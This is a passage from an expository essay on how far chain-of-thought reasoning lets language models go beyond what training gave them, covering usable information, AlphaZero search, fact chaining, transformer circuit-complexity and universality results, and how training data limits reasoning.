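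Whichever rule is right, it applies only after the new idea has come up, and in this case the idea came from a friend. Steele and Stefánsson treat the man's oversight like a nineteenth-century physicist's ignorance of relativity, because both affect decisions similarly. But the two are quite different when the question is what training limits, because the man already knew about surprise parties and might have thought of one himself with more reflection.

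Once a good hypothesis is on the list, working out how strongly the evidence favors it can be easy. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes adding the new model and recalculating, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "extending the conversation". If the coin reasoner did this after 1,000 tosses and gave alternation a prior of one in a million, the odds would favor alternation over the fair coin by about 10^295 to one.

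### Noticing failure and generating alternatives

Gelman and Shalizi think that statisticians already escape their hypothesis spaces by methods other than Bayesian updating. After fitting a model, statisticians use it to simulate data and compare the results with the real data. A fair coin has about a one in half a million chance of switching between heads and tails on every one of 20 tosses, so a reasoner that counted switches would soon suspect that its model was wrong, even without an alternative. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physicists around 1900, who could tell from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

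The check works only if the reasoner looks at the right feature. If it counts heads, it finds 10 in 20 tosses, the number expected from a fair coin. Counting switches between heads and tails would reveal the pattern, but a reasoner that thinks to count them is already close to the idea of alternation.

A failed check can also suggest where to look for a better model. In their work on American elections, Gelman and colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the survey data, but the researchers had to come up with a new one themselves. They let the effect vary by state and found that the difference in how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

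A reasoner can leave its hypothesis space only if it has a way to notice when its current hypotheses fail and a generator of new ones. Like any learner, the generator needs a bias to do better than chance, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that learning theory leaves the choice of this bias to human designers.

In a trained model, much of the generator's bias presumably comes from training. A defender of the four-step argument can therefore say that the true hypothesis space is everything the generator could ever produce. Wu cites work on human learning that draws a similar line between the hypotheses a learner could have and the ones it is currently considering. On this view, a coin reasoner that starts writing rules about previous tosses and arrives at alternation is still within its space. But a space defined this way might contain every program up to some enormous length. The theorems about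 where beliefs settle would not describe how a reasoner moves through it, because they assume the reasoner weighs every hypothesis from the start.

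## What can thinking add when no new data come in?

A reasoner can come up with a new hypothesis, or follow an old one further, while its evidence stays the same. Information theory seems to leave no room for this to help. The standard measure of how much X reveals about Y is their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which is the average logarithmic loss of the best possible predictor of Y. H(Y | X) is the same quantity for a predictor that also knows X. The data-processing inequality states that for any function t,

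I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

When no new data come in, a model can reason only from its prompt and whatever training stored in its weights, so its conclusions cannot carry more information about the world than these already did. This seems to prove the argument's third step, that thinking helps only within limits set by training.

People and programs can give better answers after thinking. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) gives an example from the language model GPT-4. Asked whether 420 is 60 percent of 700, it answered no. Then, without being given any new information, it multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420 and corrected itself.

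### Information that a reasoner can use

Suppose two fair coins have been flipped and an observer has to say whether they match. Together, the coins determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. But if the observer can use only rules that depend on a single coin, it can do no better than guess. If someone writes the correct answer, "same" or "different", on a card, the observer can always be right by reading it, although the card adds no information beyond what the two coins already provide.

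Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that captures this difference. They start with a set V of the prediction rules that an observer is able to use. A rule f turns an observation x into probabilities for Y, and the observer's remaining uncertainty is the average loss of its best rule:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[x](Y)].

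The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. For the observer of the coins, the loss is one bit with or without a look at the table, so the usable information is zero. With the card it is one bit. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies again. With a more limited V, processing can sometimes increase the usable information, as writing the card did for the observer of the coins.

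Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a human reader can use only after it is decrypted. The encrypted and decrypted versions still carry the same mutual information about any question, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the encrypted version and the public key.

The inequality therefore limits the information in a model's weights and prompt, while reasoning changes how much of that information the model can use. A model that can take only small steps may still compute a complicated t(X) by writing down each result and reading it at the next step, though the network and the number of steps limit what it can compute this way.

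### Structure from short rules

A short rule can have consequences that take a great deal of learning to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure this with a quantity they call epiplexity. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its average loss on the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, or the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can find. The remaining loss is what looks random to such an observer.

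In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, would look after 48 applications of a fixed rule. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30 they made no progress, although the first row determines the last one exactly. With rule 54 they kept improving throughout training and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run.

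A second experiment tested deliberation more directly, by having some models predict the outcome of rule 54 immediately while others could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the models that answered immediately did better, and they had to learn more and more about the patterns that drift across the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out the rows suddenly did better and needed a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. If so, a model that can work step by step may need to learn much less in training than one that has to answer immediately.

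### Search over known rules

Board games are the clearest case of large gains without outside data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random weights and only the rules of each game. For each position, its network outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play, and an estimate of the game's result.

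Before AlphaZero moves, it runs a search that improves on its network's first guess. Each round of the search follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, and the network evaluates that position. The search then updates the average value of every move along the line. The next round favors moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits.

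Suppose the network gives 70 percent to capturing a bishop and 5 percent to a quiet pawn move. The search tries the capture first, but a few moves further on, the capture turns out to lose the queen. The capture's average value falls, so the search visits the pawn move more and more often, and AlphaZero plays it. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's first guess closer to the search's visit counts and its estimate of the outcome closer to the game's actual result, so the next search starts from a better first guess.

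After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero's gains came from search and training together. An experiment with its Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, separates the two. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning. Without search, the network played its first guess and scored 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network scored 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players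 in the world, scored 3,739.

Both cases used the same weights, and also the same concepts, if legal moves and the network's evaluations count as concepts. The extra 2,130 points came from computation. But the search depended on exact rules for working out what would follow from any move, and on a network trained for that particular game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

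### Chaining local knowledge

Most questions do not come with exact rules, and a model may instead have to connect facts that it learned separately. Articles about France mention that its capital is Paris, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts discuss the climate of France's capital in those words. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) use this example in *Why think step by step?* to explain why intermediate steps help.

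Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and A affects C only through B. A model has often seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. It can still calculate

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A).

If B matches A 90 percent of the time and C matches B 90 percent of the time, C matches A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A direct estimate would be about 50 percent. If the model has learned the links imperfectly and puts each at 85 percent, reasoning through the chain gives 74.5 percent, which is still much closer to the truth. Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version of this for chains of variables, assuming an idealised learner whose estimates are pulled towards equal probabilities wherever it lacks data.

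They then tested the idea on small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. They generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and random connections between them. Each training sample usually showed only a small neighbourhood of connected variables. In each world, the researchers chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair. After training, they had the models predict one member from the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables.

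The models predicted much better when they generated other variables first, and they did about as well with variables they chose themselves as with the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also did not help much when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, or when they grouped variables that had little to do with each other, because in that case the models had not learned any reliable relationships to combine. Reasoning also saved data, since a model trained on full samples that included the test pairs needed over three times as much training to predict those pairs equally well without intermediate steps.

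These were tiny models in artificial worlds, but much larger models also fail to combine facts they have learned. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large language models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models had learned every fact involved, but they answered only 37 to 64 percent of questions correctly when they had to chain two facts from memory, and at most 12 percent when they had to chain four or more. When the prompt listed the facts, under invented names, they chained up to three with at least 94 percent accuracy. This suggests that a chain of thought helps partly by moving facts from the weights into the text, where the model can combine them more easily.

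*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to chain facts internally, without written steps, if they have lots of training data. Even a trillion tokens (pieces of text) may not be enough to make this reliable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), eight-billion-parameter models trained on that much text were given three people's birth years and, for each person, the name of someone else born that year. When asked for the birth year of one of those others, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third by guessing.

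### Why limited minds learn by thinking

Psychologists have studied the same puzzle in people. Lombrozo reviews four ways in which people learn without new observations: explaining something to themselves, simulating it in their heads, drawing analogies and reasoning from premises. For example, most people can work out which way the last of three interlocking gears will turn by picturing them. Students who explain a text to themselves learn more from it, and this especially helps them with problems that go beyond the text. Trying to explain how a zip works also shows people that they understand it less well than they thought.

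Lombrozo's solution to the puzzle is that thinking puts knowledge into a form that other mental processes can use. For example, it is much easier to tell whether a long Roman numeral is even after rewriting it in ordinary digits. Only a mind with unlimited resources could draw every conclusion as soon as it learned the premises. The conclusions are endless, and a limited mind does not know which it will need, so it works them out on demand.

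Thinking can also lead to false conclusions. Lombrozo notes that people prefer explanations with few unexplained causes. This preference works like a hidden premise, so the conclusion is reliable only if the premise suits the subject. If it doesn't, more deliberation could make a reasoner more confident in a mistake.

### Belief about unproved statements

Thinking should also change a reasoner's probabilities, but ordinary probability theory does not explain how. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish uncertainty that requires observation, such as how an unseen coin landed, from uncertainty that calculation can resolve, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. In standard probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, an ideal Bayesian reasoner must already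 be certain of that digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a different standard, based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits using an efficiently computable strategy with limited possible losses. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too hard to compute, a trader could keep profiting by selling those shares. Only about one digit in ten is a 7, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

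They prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. It learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it could prove the individual cases, and its beliefs become consistent in the limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, it does not select which questions to work on, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. But it shows that, in principle, beliefs can improve systematically through computation alone.

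Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss the problem of old evidence. A perfect Bayesian has weighed every theory against all its evidence from the start, so facts it already knows can't later add support to a theory. Yet physicists rightly counted the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity, although they had known about it for decades. A reasoner that has to think up its theories can learn a great deal from data it already has. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well their algorithm handles such cases.

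### Where the gains stop

The third step of the argument therefore holds, but it is compatible with very large gains. A model limited to a fixed set of concepts can still become far better at prediction, or at Go, by thinking.

Some questions can't be answered by reasoning because they would take too much computation, such as what a well-encrypted message says. Others can't be answered with any amount of computation, because neither the data nor the known rules determine the answer. If X and Y are independent, neither X nor anything computed from it provides usable information about Y, whatever rules the observer can use. AlphaZero can work out a strong reply to any move, but it can't work out what a particular opponent ate for breakfast from the rules of chess. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that running a simulation in physics makes the hidden consequences of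 a theory available to a limited observer. However, the simulation alone cannot establish that the theory is true.

Chaining has the same limit. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins, and C always shows the same face as A. A reasoner that has seen only A with B and B with C will find no relation in either pair, so chaining them will give C a 50 percent chance of matching A. It would have seen the same statistics if C always showed the opposite face. To learn how A and C are related, it needs to observe them together or get a reliable report from something that has.

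## What can a chain of thought compute in principle?

Some conclusions follow from what a model already knows but take thousands of steps to reach. If a language model's design prevented it from carrying out those steps, no amount of deliberation would help, and the argument's first premise would rule out a great deal. Computer scientists study what the design allows by asking which problems a model could solve with ideal weights and as much text as it needed to write.

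### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that processes text in layers. It turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. This is a single pass, and it has the same number of layers however long the question is.

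Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone calls out pairs of positions to swap: first and second, second and fifth, first and third, fourth and fifth. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA and finally CEBAD. Following a thousand swaps this way takes a thousand steps in sequence. A team working in parallel could combine consecutive swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, then combine those in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

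Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The class TC0 consists of the problems that wide but shallow circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs yes if most of its inputs are yes. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for example), and the longest path from input to output must stay within a fixed limit, however long the question is.

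A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). This assumes that the bits it uses for each number grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins them, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. If the number of bits per number is also fixed, the transformer can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

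Following five cups is probably outside TC0, though shallow circuits are enough for four or fewer. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, where the depth of the circuit can grow with the logarithm of the question's length, as it does in the merging method. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, every single-pass transformer fails on some long enough list of swaps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes that premise as widely believed but unproved. Such proofs are very hard to find. For general circuits, the confirmed lower bounds on the number of gates needed for problems of this sort are only linear. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed that a proof by an OpenAI model, published in November 2026, seems to imply that finding duplicates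 in a list takes slightly more than linearly many gates. Independent specialists have yet to verify this.

### Writing down the row

The cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down the row after each swap. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap. There are 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that writing a result and reading it back resets the depth of the computation to zero. The model can then use all its layers again for the next step.

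They tested this on small transformers, using a harder version in which each instruction could rearrange all five objects at once. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Models trained to write out each intermediate arrangement solved the task. In similar experiments, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found perfect accuracy with a chain at every length tested, and accuracy no better than chance when the researchers erased it.

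The content of the chain matters because it carries the intermediate results. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots before answering and did no better than if it had answered immediately.

They also proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. The numbers that mark each position in the text also store the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, and the small network in the layer computes the gate's output. This needs only a fixed number of bits per number, and the list of numbers for each token grows with the logarithm of the question's length. But the construction may use different weights for each question length.

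### More steps, more problems

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure the power of written steps against a Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. It is slow, but it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. For questions of length n, they prove that

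TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²).

TIME(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve after writing about t(n) tokens. A transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing about one token per step, and a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

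In the proof of the first part, the transformer writes a log of the machine's work. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it works out what each cell contains from the log. It adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then.

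| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for what a computer can solve efficiently, but a polynomial-time solution can still take far too long in practice. If a question of n tokens takes n³ steps to solve, the model has to write a billion tokens to answer a 1,000-token question.

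A very short chain adds little because there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can check them all at once, as Li and colleagues point out. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 different chains.

The first part of Merrill and Sabharwal's result assumes an idealised transformer. The number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the total length of the text, attention averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and the network's design differs slightly from the standard one. Real models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, provided they encode the distance between tokens.

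No fixed number of steps is enough for every problem. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that allowing slightly longer chains always makes more problems solvable. For inputs of length n, for example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n. Even simple tasks can require long chains. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers whose attention considers only the best match. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the number of steps these transformers need to multiply two numbers or find a median is at least proportional to the length of the input.

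### One set of weights for every program

These theorems show that for each problem, some set of weights solves it. They don't rule out that every new problem needs new weights, in which case training would still determine what a model can compute. A stronger claim is that one fixed set of weights can run any program in the prompt. A model with those weights would be like a general-purpose computer rather than a pocket calculator, which has to be rebuilt to do anything new.

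*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the stronger claim by constructing a single transformer of fixed size. Its prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions to move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or stop. The transformer follows these instructions and writes down each step. For every function a computer can compute, some prompt makes this transformer compute it. There are infinitely many such functions, so the transformer can't have memorised them all. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention that uses only the best matches.

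Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model trained for general use. They converted a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape, into 2,027 rules for responding to pairs of symbols. With a single prompt, Gemini applied all 2,027 correctly. To run a program, a simple loop shows the model the first two symbols of a long string, adds the model's answer of one or two symbols to the end, and moves forward by one symbol. Because the model always outputs its most likely answer and gets every rule right, it can in principle run any program this way without changing its weights.

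This result is striking because nobody trained Gemini as a Turing machine, but Gemini only had to act as a lookup table with 2,027 entries. The string outside its context window (the text it can read at once) stored the program and all the intermediate results. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that a large enough transformer with random weights can almost certainly imitate any other in a given class, if someone chooses suitable numbers to represent the input. That kind of universality requires no training, which is another reason not to read too much into universality.

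### Finite windows and rounded numbers

Many proofs of universality let the context window or the number of bits grow with the problem. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this describes a family of ever larger models, whereas the models people use have a fixed window and fixed precision. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) shows that a model with a finite window can be in only finitely many states. Even so, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens allow 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. A laptop also has only finitely many states, yet it can run programs its manufacturer never had in mind.

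Cui and colleagues show that what a system can compute depends on what happens when its context window fills up. If the system replaces old text with a summary of limited length, it has only a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If it adds new tokens to the end of a queue, as in the Gemini experiment but only one at a time, it can use memory proportional to the length of the question. If it can freely read and write external storage, it can run any program.

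Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that a transformer of fixed size needs a window about as long as the memory the problem requires, however many steps the solution takes. Many puzzles need little memory but a very long time. Li and Wang also point out that the prompt doesn't have to contain the right program. A transformer could run a universal search, which looks for a program that solves the problem. In theory this is slower than the best possible method by only a constant factor, but that factor can be astronomical. The watcher that tried programs one by one to find the lift rule had the same problem.

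According to Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, a single transformer with fixed precision also can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, because the codes that mark positions start to repeat and the attention on a single token can become so small that it rounds to zero. Li and Wang avoid this by adjusting how the model encodes positions as the window grows. Qiao and colleagues instead leave the transformer unchanged, give it a memory, a loop and simple tools, and prove that such systems can carry out any computation. A longer prompt can also make a transformer's outputs for two different questions too similar for it to answer both well, as *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows.

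Low precision is not much of a limitation, though, for computations of limited length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a transformer whose weights take only three values and whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the running time. A computation of a billion steps would therefore need only about one and a half times as many layers as one of a million steps.

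### What the first premise still rules out

The argument's first premise is that a reasoner can select only hypotheses it can represent. This rules out very little for a model with enough steps and memory. Any hypothesis that a computer could use to make predictions can be written as a program, and a model with frozen weights can run programs that played no part in its training. So the first kind of confinement, in which the watcher has no way to represent the lift, is a weak limit for such a model.

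A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the program has to come from somewhere. Most of these theorems are existence proofs, in which a mathematician picks the weights, so they don't show what training produces. Cui and colleagues likewise point out that universality doesn't show whether a model can acquire a solution or use it reliably. In the Gemini experiment, the researchers wrote the rules and the model only followed them. The model could have run a program for the lift rule in the same way, but someone, or the model itself, would first have had to think of the lift.

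## Which answers does a chain of thought find in practice?

Whether a model thinks of the lift depends partly on chance, because language models produce text by sampling. If a model writes a correct chain of thought with probability p, it needs about 1/p attempts on average to produce one, so the answer is reachable if the budget covers roughly that many.

### Twenty steps, each right half the time

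Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right half the time if the earlier ones are right. A whole chain is then correct with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If the model can check only its final answer, it has to write about a million chains. If it can check every step, it repeats each one until it passes. That takes two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total. Less frequent checks fall in between:

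| Steps between checks | Average tries at each stretch | Number of stretches | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | about 21 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 20,480 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 640 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

If the correct steps in a chain of thought have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a search that checks only the final answer needs about 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) chains, while one that checks every step needs about 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ attempts at single steps.

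The weights and the prior probability of the correct chain are the same in every row of the table, but the prior still affects how many tries the search needs. If the model got each step right 90 percent of the time, about eight chains would be enough without any intermediate checks. If one step had a probability of one in a million, the search would need about a million tries at that step, even with a perfect checker. If a step had a probability of zero, the search would never get past it.

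The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepts every correct step and lets through one in 20 wrong steps, about 38 percent of the finished chains are entirely correct. Without a checker, even a million chains would leave the correct answer buried among wrong ones. The model could pick its most frequent answer, but that works only if the correct answer comes up more often than any wrong one.

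Some problems don't allow intermediate checks. The watcher that tried every 40-character program for the lift rule faced about 10^59 candidates, because each character has 30 possibilities. If it could check each character separately, it would need at most 1,200 tries. But half a program usually predicts nothing, so the watcher gets no feedback until the program is complete.

### Why training can miss a function the model could compute

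Training can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a model sees 16 bits and has to say whether the number of ones in eight particular positions is odd or even, without being told which eight. Computer scientists call this problem parity. A shallow circuit can solve it once the positions are filled in, but there are 12,870 ways to choose them. Gradient descent struggles because a guess with seven of the eight positions right gives the correct answer for exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. With 200 bits and 100 relevant positions, there are about 10^59 possibilities, roughly as many as there were programs in the lift example.

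Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that if the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the input's length, no method that uses a polynomial number of slightly noisy gradients can learn parity from the answers alone. The proof assumes worst-case noise and a model that handles each example separately. An algebraic method that compares examples finds the relevant bits quickly, so parity is not inherently hard to learn.

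Learning parity becomes much easier if the training data include intermediate results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, give the learner the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the full set. With 16 bits there are only 120 possible pairs, and the learner can identify the right one because its parity always matches the label, whereas a wrong pair's parity matches only half the time. They prove that a simple recurrent network can then learn parity in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The result extends to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the training data contain enough intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm could learn some of these problems from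 the answers alone.

Kim and Suzuki show that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it sees the correct intermediate steps. It can also learn parity while building on its own earlier steps during training, if a consistency check filters out the uninformative ones.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of this kind of difficulty, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, reveal a non-negligible amount about the answer. In their "cycle task", a model reads a list of connections between 2n points, which form either one ring or two rings of n points each, and has to say whether two given points lie on the same ring. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. The amount of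 training that small transformers needed rose steeply with n, and one with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations when n was seven or more.

Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained from scratch can learn a task efficiently only if its globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, training fails on a variant of the cycle task. It still fails when the model can write intermediate text but isn't trained on what to write. When they trained models to write out the path from one point to the next, each step depended on only three tokens, and the models learned the task easily.

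Intermediate steps help training the way checks help sampling, by dividing one improbable discovery into several probable ones. But someone has to supply the steps, either on purpose or in ordinary text that contains worked solutions. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that prompts asking for a chain of thought lead a model to split a problem into sub-tasks it mastered in pretraining. This gives the four-step argument some support, since the pieces come from training even if nobody had put them together before.

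A model trained on worked steps may still learn the wrong rule. Abbe and colleagues found that a model trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve. It succeeded when each step could draw only on the question and the previous point. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, attribute such failures to shortcuts. A model that reads its whole chain can fit the training data by relying on text outside the current sub-task, and it then fails when that text changes. The model could learn the right rule, but it learns the shortcut because the shortcut is simpler. A bias towards simplicity helped neural networks in the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, but here it leads them to the wrong rule.

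### How much thinking the training data can support

If a model has learned a step slightly wrong, repeating it may make its answer worse. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculate when this happens in a simplified model. Each task has a linear formula with D hidden coefficients, which the model must estimate from L examples of the formula's inputs and outputs in the prompt. A single attention layer is trained on M such tasks to make an estimate in one step. At test time it repeats the step, writing down each estimate and reading it back, so its chain of thought is a series of estimates.

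Every step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, which depends on what the layer learned and on the examples in the prompt. Some parts of the error may shrink while others grow. Suppose one part starts at 1 and halves with each step, while another starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% with each step. The total error falls from 1.01 to about 0.025 after eight steps, then rises to about 1.17 after 50.

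Part of the error grows as the model reasons if it trained on too few different tasks. With no noise and twice as many examples in each prompt as hidden numbers, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 training tasks per hidden number, or 350 tasks for 100 hidden numbers. Above the threshold, the error shrinks exponentially towards zero, while below it the error falls at first and then rises. Just below the threshold, halving the shortfall in tasks roughly doubles the number of steps the model can take before the error starts to rise.

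The prompt imposes a separate limit. If it contains half as many examples as there are hidden numbers, at least half of the initial error remains, no matter how many tasks the model trained on or how long it reasons, because the examples don't determine all the hidden numbers. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same broad pattern in experiments with softmax attention, where the error fell more gradually.

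*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a closely related model to study test tasks that differ from the training tasks. In this model, a skill is a direction in the space of inputs. If a new task depends on skills that the training data barely cover, extra reasoning steps can increase the error. Training on a diverse, relevant and hard set of tasks gives the best results.

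A model can also learn a rule that keeps working for more steps than its training chains contained. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026), each task is to find D hidden numbers from examples in the prompt, and the model trains on M tasks with worked chains of K gradient descent steps. If each prompt has more examples than there are hidden numbers, the model learns the exact rule once M(K − 1) exceeds D. For 100 hidden numbers, just over 100 tasks with two-step chains would be enough, or just over ten with eleven-step chains. The model can then continue correctly far beyond K steps. With fewer examples per prompt, adding training chains can at first make long reasoning worse, because the model learns to build on its own estimates before it learns to correct them.

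This theory covers only linear regression, where each thought is a better or worse estimate of the same numbers. It leaves out language models' ability to abandon one approach and try another. Still, it makes the third step of the argument more precise. In the models it covers, training limits reasoning through the accuracy of the rule they learn, and an accurate rule works on tasks the model has never seen.

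### Is reasoning outside the training data a mirage?

Some experiments suggest that language models learn rules that are much less general. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

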